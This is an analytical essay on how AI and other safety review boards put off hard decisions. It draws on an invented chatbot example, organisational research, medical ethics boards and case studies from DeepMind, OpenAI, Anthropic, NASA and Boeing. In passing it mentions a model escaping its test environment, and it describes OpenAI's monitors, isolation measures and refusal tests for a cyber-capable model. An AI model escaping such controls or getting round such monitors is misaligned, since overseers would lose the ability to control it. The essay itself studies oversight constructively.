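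OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals instead applies once another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must meet the conditions described earlier, including staying more protective than the rival. This last condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards repeatedly as rivals launch with weaker ones. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 9 out of 10 and a rival launches with 5. OpenAI could go down to 6 and still be more protective. If a third company then launches with 3, OpenAI could go down to 4.

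The condition that OpenAI mustn't meaningfully raise the overall risk should stop this slide, but how well it works depends on the kind of harm. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, OpenAI's safeguards against the same attack prevent less, and relaxing them may change little. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that escapes its test environment or acts without permission. A rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer to run, so it is a poor reason to give OpenAI's reviewers less time to examine that model.

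## How a review board puts off a hard question

A review board that has enough staff and time, and the authority to stop a launch, can still leave the hardest question unanswered. *Deferral* means that the board leaves a safety question undecided at the meeting where somebody raised it, whether or not it sets a later date. Deferral is easy to miss in the minutes because each postponement usually comes with a sensible reason.

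In this invented example, a company runs a companion chatbot, which people talk to as they would to a friend. It has 100 million users, and anyone aged 16 or over can sign up, because an engineer copied that age limit from another product. The safety team worries that 16- and 17-year-olds will come to depend on the chatbot or follow bad advice from it in a crisis. The product team says lonely teenagers find it helpful. The safety team asks the review board, which meets every quarter, whether the chatbot should be open to 16-year-olds or only to adults.

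### Three meetings without an answer

In January the question is last on the agenda, behind two launches with fixed dates, and the board reaches it with ten minutes left. Everyone agrees that it deserves a proper discussion, so the chair moves it to the next meeting, in April. Doing this once is reasonable, since a rushed decision might be a bad one. But in April there will be other launches with fixed dates, and they will probably go first too.

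Near the end of the January meeting, a member asks how many teenagers use the chatbot and whether it harms them. The board *asks for more data*. Nobody says which findings would lead the board to close the chatbot to teenagers, so the researchers can't tell what to measure or when they have enough data.

In April they report that about 2% of users are 16 or 17, and that the heaviest users among them are lonelier than the rest. They can't tell whether the chatbot makes teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers use it more. Board members on both sides find support in the report for what they already thought. The board settles on a *conditional approval*, which lets a product go ahead if somebody does specified work, often after release. The chatbot can stay open to 16-year-olds if "the company" introduces better age checks and a way to reach a human counsellor.

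The minutes give no name, date or budget for either condition. The product team and the safety team each assume that the other will build the age checks. The approval stands even if nobody does the work, because the board never said that it would lapse.

At the same meeting the board *narrows the question*. The product team wants to launch a voice mode in May, so a member suggests that they at least settle whether the voice can flirt with users under 18. The board decides that it can't. This is probably a good decision, but the minutes now list teenage safety as "addressed" when the board still hasn't decided whether teenagers should use the chatbot at all.

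In July somebody asks what happened to the age checks, and nobody knows. The company's lawyers are following a child safety bill, so the board *passes the question to another body*, a working group on age policy. The group has useful expertise but can only advise, so the question will return to the board in October at the earliest. The board also *promises to set a threshold later*. It agrees to close the chatbot to under-18s if harm reaches "an unacceptable level", which it will define when it has better measurements. A good threshold takes work, but until the board picks a number, no incident report can show that the chatbot has crossed it.

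The minutes of these three meetings show that the board spent a lot of time on teenagers. The company has a research report, two conditions, a rule about flirting and a working group, but 16-year-olds can still sign up. An auditor will more easily spot that the board has put off the question by starting from its original wording and reading forward for a yes or no answer.

### Who pays for the delay

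The default in this example is that the chatbot stays open to teenagers while the board makes up its mind. Suppose it has 100 million users in January and grows by 10% a month. If we count one person using it for one month as a user-month, each wait covers more use than the one before:

| Wait | Users in each month (millions) | User-months (millions) | Of which aged 16 or 17 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
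| January to March | 100, 110, 121 | 331 | 6.6 |
| April to June | 133, 146, 161 | 441 | 8.8 |
| July to September | 177, 195, 214 | 586 | 11.7 |

Three months of 10% monthly growth multiply the number of users by 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.331, so each postponement covers about a third more user-months than the last. If one teenage user-month in 100,000 ends in a crisis that the chatbot made worse, about 66 such cases occur during the first postponement and about 88 during the second. The minutes use the same words for both postponements, so a member who thought the first was acceptable could easily approve the second without noticing that it exposes more users.

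Now suppose the chatbot instead stays closed to under-18s until the board decides. If each teenager would have brought in $2 a month, the company gives up about $13 million during the first wait and $18 million during the second. The product manager will see that loss in every monthly report, so she has good reason to ask for the first slot on the agenda, hurry the researchers and offer to build the age checks herself.

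When the chatbot stays open, the delay harms teenagers and their parents, who don't know that the board is meeting. Only the safety team is likely to press for an answer, and it has other launches to review.

Keeping the product closed also has a downside, because some teenagers would have benefited from the chatbot, and they aren't at the meeting either. The product team will also press for approval, and a tired board may agree just to get the item off its agenda. A closed default makes the board more likely to answer, but the answer still depends on reviewers who can resist that pressure.

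### Why boards do this

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, showed how a group could put off a hard question without anyone intending to. They described organisations whose goals are inconsistent, whose members don't really understand how their own processes work, and where people come and go while decisions are being made. They had universities in mind, but a board that has to weigh growth against safety when nobody knows how the technology affects teenagers is in a similar position.

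The researchers compare a decision-making meeting to a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. They simulated this on a computer with ten decisions, 20 problems and ten decision-makers over 20 periods. Each problem attached to a decision adds to the energy people must spend before the decision can be made. In every period, people and problems move to whichever available decision looks closest to completion.

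A decision can then go through in one of three ways. In *resolution*, people put in enough work to solve the problems attached to it. In *flight*, the problems move to some other decision, and the original one goes through without solving them. In *oversight*, people make the decision quickly, before any problem has attached itself. (The word here means overlooking something, and has nothing to do with supervision.)

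The chatbot company could use both flight and oversight. Suppose arguments about teenagers hold up the voice mode until the board sends the age question to a working group. If the board then approves the voice mode within minutes, it has decided by flight. If it also approves a new memory feature that month and nobody mentions teenagers, because everyone thinks of them as the working group's responsibility, it has decided by oversight.

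Cohen and colleagues ran the simulation in 324 versions, with different workloads, structures and orders of arrival. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of their ten decisions but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. In organisations with a hierarchy, important decisions were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. Among decisions that came up early, 86% of the important ones were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones.

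More staff would help only partly. Under the lightest workload, the organisations had three times the energy they needed to solve every problem, yet they still made 45% of their decisions by flight or oversight. Structure made a large difference: 58% of decisions solved problems when each problem could attach to only one decision, compared with 26% when problems could move freely, although decisions usually took longer under the stricter structure. One combination of conditions produced an organisation that solved almost no problems but would look excellent on a dashboard that counts completed reviews, because it made virtually every decision put to it, with little effort.

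All of these results follow from rules that the researchers chose, so they are not evidence about real boards. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) notes that people often invoke the garbage can model but rarely study it, and that critics have called it a metaphor. The paper rebuilds the model with queues of problems, people and solutions that meet at random.

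Sometimes, though, people keep a question from the board on purpose. In the early 1960s the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers who study power only by watching decisions miss half of it. People also have power if they can confine decisions to safe issues, through procedures or through shared ideas about what is worth discussing. Bachrach and Baratz called this *nondecision-making*. At the chatbot company, whoever writes the agenda could list the item as "wording of the age notice", and the board would then discuss only the wording. Or the safety team might never submit the question, because the last person who raised something similar got a reputation for being difficult.

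*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the concept of nondecisions confuses covert control by particular people with a general bias in how an institution works, and that it gives researchers little help in studying either. Covert control may leave a trace, such as an email asking the chair to drop an item, but there may be nothing to find if the safety team never submits the question. An auditor who treats every missing item as proof of hidden power is making a claim that no evidence could disprove. Auditors can start by comparing the questions that reviewers submitted or drafted with the agendas that the board received, and asking who made each change.

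A third explanation, from psychology, is that people put off choices when they have good reasons on both sides. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes experiments, published by Tversky and Shafir the year before, in which students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99 or wait to learn more, and 34% chose to wait. A second group could also buy a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, and 46% chose to wait. A third group could buy the Sony or an inferior Aiwa at its full price of $105, and only 24% chose to wait. Adding a second option increased waiting only when it was a serious rival to the first.

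In another of the experiments, which used real goods, eighty students earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and kept the money by default. When they could swap it for a metal pen worth more than $2, 75% did, but only 47% swapped when they could choose between that pen and a pair of plastic ones. The harder choice led more students to stay with the default. In the chatbot example, the default is to leave the chatbot open.

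Later work has weakened this explanation considerably. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined the published data and reported 40 new experiments with 26,703 participants in total. Their results cast doubt on whether the effect replicates. Simonson also co-wrote the 1993 paper, so the criticism does not come from a rival group. I would not rely on the CD player study to make a case against a board.

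There are other possible explanations. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost them money and brought no material benefit. The difference disappeared when one option was clearly best. Retirement saving inspired the paper, because people who postpone choosing a plan gain time to compare plans but save nothing in the meantime. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia's simpler model assumes that people defer any choice they haven't made by a certain time, according to Medical Xpress' *People more likely to defer making decisions the longer they wait* (2016). That fits the January meeting well, because the board ran out of time.

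These experiments and models concern individuals, mostly making small choices for themselves. A board has a chair, a record and members who answer for different departments, and any of these could make deferral more or less common. The explanations also suggest different remedies. A longer meeting would help a board that ran out of time, but not one where an executive keeps the question off the agenda.

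### When waiting is right

Some postponements are good decisions. A board should wait when

chance that new evidence changes the decision × gain from changing it > harm expected meanwhile

To apply this to the chatbot, we need to measure everything in the same unit, and we use dollars, though they are a crude measure of harm to teenagers. Suppose that in January the board leans towards closing the chatbot to under-18s, and estimates that each month of use by one teenager does, on average, $1 more harm than good. Waiting until April with the chatbot open therefore does about $6.6 million more harm than good.

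The board expects a three-month study to settle whether the chatbot helps or harms teenagers. It estimates a 20% chance that the study will show more good than harm, in which case keeping the chatbot open for the following year would be worth $50 million more than closing it. The expected gain from waiting is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million. This is more than the $6.6 million cost of waiting, so the board is right to wait in January if the study will report by April.

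In April the study is inconclusive and a member proposes another. The chatbot has grown by a third, which raises the harm expected during the wait to $8.8 million and the gain from a correct change of mind to about $67 million, so growth alone doesn't change the answer. But the researchers have already tried the most promising approach, and the board now puts the chance of learning something decisive at 10%. The expected gain is therefore $6.7 million, less than the $8.8 million of harm, so the board should decide in April with the evidence it has.

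With these figures, waiting makes sense only if the chance that more data would change the decision is above about 13%. The figures are guesses, and a board could argue about them at length. But people tend to leave out this chance, so it is reasonable to ask a member who wants more data what result would change their vote and how likely that result is.

If no result would change the decision, the study can't justify any delay. People do wait for information that wouldn't change their decision. In another experiment that Shafir and colleagues describe, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those who knew they had passed, 54% bought it, as did 57% of those who knew they had failed. Among students who didn't yet know their result, only 32% bought it, and 61% preferred to pay $5 to postpone the decision until the result came out. About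 30% of the students who knew their result also chose to pay and wait, so some people just like to keep an option open. But uncertainty about the result roughly doubled that share, even though most students would have bought the holiday either way.

The formula should count only the harm that an immediate decision would prevent. If the board leans towards keeping the chatbot open, waiting with it open adds no harm by the board's own estimate. It can approve 16-year-olds now and look again when the study's results are in. Waiting adds harm in the case above, where the board thinks the product should probably close but leaves it open.

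Even then, the board may have a better choice than waiting. It could close the chatbot to under-18s in January and run the study with 2,000 teenagers whose parents have agreed and who have a counsellor to call. That would expose 2,000 teenagers to the chatbot instead of two million. A planned trial can also compare users with non-users, which the company's ordinary usage data can't do. A safety team that hears "we need more data" should ask whether anyone can collect it without keeping the product open to everybody.

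### How medical research boards defer

Medical research has the opposite default, so a study is on hold until the board approves it. In the United States, an *institutional review board* must approve most studies on people that the government conducts or funds. *Approval of Research with Conditions* (2010), guidance from the American health department (HHS), explains the board's options. The board can approve a study, with or without conditions, or reject it. It can also require changes and "defer or table" the study, which then may not proceed until the board has reviewed the revised version and approved it at a later meeting.

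The guidance also restricts conditional approval. A board can approve a study with conditions only if, assuming the researchers meet them, it can already make every finding the regulations require, such as that the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits. Otherwise it must not approve the study. The guidance gives a missing justification for enrolling children as one example of a gap that generally rules out approval.

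Emory IRB (2018), the board at Emory University, gives its members a simple test for when to defer. If the board can tell the researchers what to change, it can leave the approval pending while they make the changes. If it has to ask them what they are doing, it should defer. The chatbot board's April decision would fail this test. "Add a link to a crisis line" is an instruction, but the board was still asking whether the chatbot was safe for 16-year-olds, and no condition about age checks could settle that. Under the medical rules for a new study, the board would have had to defer or refuse, and the chatbot would have stayed closed to teenagers.

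Formal deferral seems to be rare, though the figures come from single committees that count outcomes differently. The Thai figures are from *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations*, the Kyrgyz ones from *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* and the Spanish ones from *Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications*.

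| Committee | Applications | Deferred or sent for reconsideration | Changes or further review before final approval | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, tropical medicine faculty | 291 | 8 (2.7%) | 268 (92.1%) | 6 (2.1%) |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2018–2022 | 138 | 3 (2.2%) | 59 (42.8%), provisionally approved | None |
| La Rioja, Spain, 2019–2020 | 125 | Not counted separately | 60 (48%) | 9 (7%) |

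In Thailand, most applications go back to the researchers at least once, and in Spain nearly half do. *The role of institutional ethics committees in Austria* reports that at one Austrian university, only about 2% of first votes were positive outright and about 68% were "preliminary positive". So these boards rarely reject or formally defer an application, but they very often withhold final approval until something changes.

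The extra time usually runs to weeks. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* followed 969 studies that committees approved in 1994. The median time to approval was 16 days for studies that needed no changes, 27 days for minor changes and 48 days for major ones. These figures leave out studies that were never approved, and some researchers give up. One of the three Kyrgyz applications sent for reconsideration was never resubmitted. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports that one study in a network of American genetics projects still had no approval after seven months and two resubmissions.

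*Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* tracks who held the file at each stage of review. Approval took 56 days on average. Researchers took an average of 36 days to answer the committee's comments, and the committee then took three more to approve. Studies that also had to go to the national committee took 161 days. Those may have been harder cases, but the figure gives some idea of how much time passing a question to a second body can add.

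The 36 days also suggest a limit to the argument about defaults. These researchers couldn't start until they replied, so they had a strong reason to hurry, and at least one still took 331 days. Under a closed default, delay holds up the people who can end it, but they may be busy or unable to answer the question.

Medical researchers often complain about their review boards. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014) notes that critics sometimes call the boards the "ethics police", and that boards at the same institution may rule differently on identical studies. Delay can hurt patients as well as researchers if it holds up a useful treatment, so some systems limit how long a board can take. According to *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, British committees must give an opinion within 60 days.

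An AI company could produce figures like the Mozambican ones from its own minutes. For each safety question, it would need the date somebody raised it, the date the board answered it, who had to act next at each point between those dates, and whether users had access to the product during that time.

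## Safety decisions that were postponed, and what followed

AI companies don't publish the questions their boards left open, so outsiders learn about them from leaks, press reports and, after a disaster, official inquiries. The AI cases below are therefore much less well documented than the two from spaceflight and aviation, and there is no public evidence that any of the AI cases led to deaths.

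### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for around $500 million. The deal reportedly required Google to create an ethics board, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. The article's writer had no idea what that would mean in practice. Google and DeepMind's leaders had to settle who, besides Google's management, would have a say in how Google used DeepMind's technology, including who would sit on the board and what it could do.

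The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies about the board and got one answer on the record. DeepMind wouldn't say who the members were or what they discussed. In January 2016, at a press conference about the company's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, chief executive Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that its business was confidential.

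DeepMind's managers also negotiated with Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Google's parent company called off the talks in late April 2021, more than seven years after Google bought DeepMind, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

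DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company to Google, when they could have refused to sign until Google named the board's members and wrote down its powers. After the sale, Google stayed in control for as long as there was no agreement, so it lost nothing by letting the talks continue.

The public record of this case is poor. Hassabis's answer suggests the board had at least started work, but it doesn't show how often the members met or whether they ever changed anything. They may have done useful work in private. The account of the independence talks comes from one newspaper's reporting.

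### Marking text written by ChatGPT

OpenAI had to decide whether to switch on a tool that would help teachers and others recognise text from ChatGPT. The tool uses *watermarking*, which hides a pattern in the text so that a detector can identify which model wrote it (Willison, 2024). The model slightly favours certain words as it writes, which readers don't notice but which becomes measurable over a few hundred words.

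On 4 August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated its tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text internally for roughly two years, and that the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper, in a passage that Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces. The published accounts give no date by which OpenAI meant to decide, and ChatGPT's text went out unmarked in the meantime.

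The evidence OpenAI had collected was mixed. A survey it commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that nearly a third of ChatGPT's users said a detector would put them off, and Digital Trends reports that 69% thought it would be unreliable and lead to false accusations of cheating.

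The users had reason to worry. In January 2023 OpenAI had released a different detector, which worked from the text alone, with no hidden pattern to look for. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If ChatGPT wrote 200 of 1,000 student essays, that detector would catch 52 of them and wrongly flag 72 of the other 800, so most of the students it flagged would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew it within the year.

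A watermark detector should make far fewer mistakes of this kind because it looks for a signal OpenAI added to the text. But a cheat can remove the watermark, for example by asking another model to reword the essay. OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution in August 2024 and said it was still considering the method while it researched alternatives.

The technical objection and the fear of losing customers probably both played a part, but only the first is a reason to keep researching. If OpenAI's managers were mainly worried about losing users to a chatbot without a watermark, more research on the watermark wouldn't have helped them decide.

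We don't know how much cheating the tool would have prevented, since students could have switched to another chatbot. The dates are fairly reliable because the Journal saw internal documents, though all the later accounts rely on its story.

### Adult mode, where waiting kept the feature off

OpenAI's "adult mode" would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. Sam Altman announced it in October 2025 and expected to launch it that December. OpenAI's management had to decide whether the feature was safe enough to release, and in particular whether the company could keep children out.

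In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving the ordinary ChatGPT through the first quarter of 2026, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. In March OpenAI postponed adult mode again without giving a new date, saying it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

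The advisers had warned about unhealthy emotional attachment, including the risk of suicide, and failures in age checks could have exposed millions of minors to explicit material, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026). This source is an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, so these details need checking against the original reporting. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode was still off in September 2026 and had no launch date.

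Because adult mode stayed off, the delay cost OpenAI revenue and kept some adults from a feature they wanted, but it exposed no teenagers to it. Anyone inside OpenAI who wanted adult mode had to come back with better age checks or better evidence. In the invented companion chatbot example, the safety team was the one that had to keep making its case.

Safety review should not get credit for the whole delay. The December postponement was about priorities. The March decision came in the same week that OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, so the company was cutting back generally. The announcements and postponements are well documented, but there is little documentation of how much weight managers gave the advisers' warnings.

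### Thresholds that companies left for later

A company that publishes a frontier safety framework has to decide what it will do about abilities that its models don't have yet. It can reasonably leave some of this for later, since nobody knows exactly what future models will be like. The risk is that the company will develop a model with one of these abilities before it has written the definitions it postponed.

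Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. By March 2025, its policy stated that a model able to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme would probably need ASL-4 protections, but Anthropic left the details of those protections to a future update.

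Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It hadn't concluded that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, and the 2023 wording no longer applied, so it could argue that it had missed no deadline. But a reader relying on the original promise would have expected a full definition of ASL-4 by then. Deadlines like this are easy to lose when a company reorganises its policy, and the only way to notice is to compare the dated versions.

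OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gave a clear test for Critical cybersecurity ability. A model would qualify if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI included an appendix of example safeguards for the level below, High, but for Critical it said only that development would halt until suitable standards existed. Well before Astra, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical abilities.

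The model arrived nearly 16 months later. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described requirements the company had been defining over the previous weeks. The table compares the framework with what OpenAI settled that summer.

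| | April 2025 framework | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for Critical | Defined | The same test |
| Development | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical standards | OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls; other Astra work continued |
| Research environments | No Critical standard yet | Stronger isolation, designed so that one break-in doesn't open a way to the internet |
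| Monitoring | No Critical standard yet | Monitors on all use of Astra with tools; after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm |
| Release | No Critical standard yet | Stronger refusals, limited access to advanced cyber abilities, and monitors that can stop a task |

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and released it two days later, on 3 September. The company had expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached that level, but it doesn't appear to have published the rewritten version even by the release date.

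It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the rule about halting development. Some Astra work continued after 7 August, but OpenAI had not yet formally classified the model as Critical, and by the time it did, it had already written the new requirements. A company that writes the standard and decides when a model has reached the Critical level can arrange for the standard to come first. An auditor could compare the date someone approved the new standard with a log of all Astra work between 7 August and 1 September.

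OpenAI has a good defence of the delay. A detailed standard written in April 2025 might have been the wrong one, because the attack on Hugging Face exposed problems the company hadn't planned for, such as monitoring that didn't cover all training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI also disclosed its concern about Astra within a day and accepted expensive delays.

But writing a standard during those weeks meant doing so while the company's largest training run stood idle and a flagship release was waiting. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, a big improvement on the 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals. The 2025 framework committed OpenAI to setting an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but didn't publish one that would show whether 91.5% is enough for a Critical model. A director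 should ask what the threshold was for refusals and whether anyone set it before seeing the result.

The dates in this case are reliable because they come from OpenAI's own posts, but those posts don't show who at the company chose the standards or whether anyone wanted stricter ones.

By December 2026 OpenAI was proposing shared thresholds of model ability for the whole industry. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass one, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare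 between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds, and the measurement would still have to be agreed before the next powerful model arrives.

### The foam action after shuttle flight STS-112

In October 2002, during the launch of space shuttle flight STS-112, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit one of the booster rockets. It came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that held the front of the shuttle to the tank. NASA needed to find out why the foam had come off and how to stop it happening again.

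Managers of NASA's shuttle programme told the tank's engineers to find the cause of the foam loss and propose a fix, but kept flying in the meantime. The next mission, STS-113, launched in November and returned safely. The deadline for the engineers' work then moved past the launch of STS-107, the shuttle Columbia's last flight.

NASA launched Columbia on 16 January 2003. Foam from the left bipod ramp came off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*. The foam breached the heat protection on the wing's leading edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air got inside the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

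The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found two reasons why managers had not resolved the shuttle's foam loss, which had happened on earlier flights and violated design requirements. They had gradually come to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. They also wanted to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on time, which encouraged them to keep flying after STS-112. The board called the delivery date an "artificial requirement".

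The record is very good because the board was set up to find out what went wrong and examined both the wreckage and NASA's management. Still, it doesn't show what would have happened if the engineers had finished on time. They might have found a fix, or managers might have accepted the foam loss as a maintenance matter again. The due date itself mattered less than the fact that no flight depended on it. If NASA had required an answer before the next launch, moving the due date would also have moved the launch, and somebody would have had to defend the delay to the people waiting for Node 2.

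### Boeing's directors and the duty of oversight

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In February 2019 Boeing's directors postponed their own inquiry into the aircraft's safety until regulators had finished their investigations or the directors themselves thought an inquiry appropriate. The 737 MAX kept flying, and on 10 March another one, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

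Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 a Delaware Court of Chancery judge allowed most of their case to go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). The suit was *derivative*, meaning that shareholders brought it on the company's behalf and any damages would go to the company. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue first, but they can skip this step if a majority of the directors couldn't judge the request fairly, for instance because those directors were likely to be liable themselves. The judge found that the shareholders could skip it for all but one of the claims, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, though she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

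The claims rested on the directors' *duty of oversight*, which lawyers often call the Caremark duty after a case from 1996. Under Delaware law, directors can breach it in two ways:

- They make no good-faith effort to set up a system that would tell them about the company's central risks.
- They have such a system but knowingly ignore the warnings it gives them.

Either way, the shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement, and courts have described this as possibly the hardest theory in corporate law on which to win. A board that asks for the facts, discusses them and decides to wait would probably avoid liability even if the decision turned out badly.

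Shareholders have a better chance in court when the neglected risk is "mission critical". The phrase became important in the case against the ice cream maker Blue Bell, where the risk was unsafe food. Courts have since applied the same principles to a drug company and a car parts supplier. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* describes the ruling on Boeing, where the risk was plane crashes, as the next guidepost.

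The judge found enough in the complaint to support both kinds of breach. According to JD Supra, Boeing had no procedure requiring managers to send the board regular safety reports and no internal system for employees to report safety concerns. The minutes showed that the directors treated the first crash as a publicity and litigation problem. They put off the inquiry and did not ask management for more information.

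This record is detailed because the shareholders obtained internal minutes and emails, but it is weaker evidence than the Columbia board's findings. The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to assume the allegations in the complaint were true. Where the documents didn't mention something that would have helped the directors, she could infer that it hadn't happened, as Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) explains. The directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million that November, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing and the Ongoing Evolution of Director Responsibilities* (2021), so no court tested the allegations at trial.

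The February decision probably did not cause the second crash. An inquiry begun that month would probably not have finished by 10 March, and the aircraft would have stayed in service unless somebody grounded it. The directors would have had a better chance of preventing the crash if they had asked management in November whether the aircraft was safe enough to keep flying, which they could have done without waiting for a full inquiry.

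A court might well treat the safety of powerful models as mission critical for an AI company, though that argument would need testing. Directors have a practical reason to care about their minutes, because if they discussed a dangerous model for two hours and the minutes record only a sales forecast, a judge may conclude early in the case that the discussion never took place. The duty protects only the company and its shareholders, so members of the public harmed by a model would need another legal claim.

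### What the postponements have in common

The kinds of delay in the invented chatbot example also occurred in these cases. OpenAI gathered surveys on the watermark and promised to set Critical standards later, while Boeing's directors waited for other bodies to report. Each step had a respectable reason at the time. The cases differ more in what happened during the delay and in who had a reason to end it.

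| Decision put off | What happened meanwhile | Who had a reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's independence | Google kept control | DeepMind's managers |
| Marking ChatGPT's text | The text went out unmarked | Teachers, who had no part in the decision |
| Adult mode | The feature stayed off | OpenAI staff who wanted to launch it |
| Safeguards for Critical models | OpenAI kept developing stronger models | Hardly anyone, until Astra |
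| Foam on the shuttle's tank | The shuttles kept flying | Future crews |
| Boeing's inquiry | The 737 MAX kept flying | Passengers, who didn't know about it |

Adult mode is the only case in which people with influence inside the organisation lost something by waiting. OpenAI's halt rule for Critical models was a similar arrangement, but it put no pressure on anyone in 2025 because no model was near the Critical level. Once Astra was near that level, the requirements took shape within weeks. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which also kept a product off the market and gave its developers a similar reason to fix the problems.

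In several cases, an outside event ended the delay before the people in charge had reached an answer. For Columbia and Boeing it was a fatal accident, and for OpenAI it was a test result. Learning from a test result is much better, but OpenAI could not control when it would come.

### How hindsight and selection mislead

In December 2002, the shuttle mission STS-113 returned safely while the question about the foam was still open, so the decision to wait seemed to managers to have worked. People who know that Columbia was later lost will find it hard to see the foam as those managers did.

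That safe flight told the managers almost nothing. Suppose they thought that foam loss caused a disaster either on one flight in 1,000 or on one in 20, and considered the two equally likely. After one safe flight, the chance that the more dangerous figure was right would be

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999) = 0.49

One safe flight would lower the probability only from 50% to 49%. Lowering it to 20% would take 28 safe flights in a row. A review board that puts off a question and feels reassured when nothing goes wrong for a quarter is also treating a short period without problems as strong evidence of safety.

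Hindsight can also make a reasonable decision look reckless. A board that accepts a risk of one in 1,000 for a good reason will occasionally be unlucky. A fair judgment depends on what its members knew at the time, what they could easily have found out, and what they expected to gain by waiting. By this standard, the shuttle managers decided badly, because the foam loss already violated their own design requirements. If the complaint was accurate, the case against Boeing's directors is also strong, because they could have asked management for more information and didn't.

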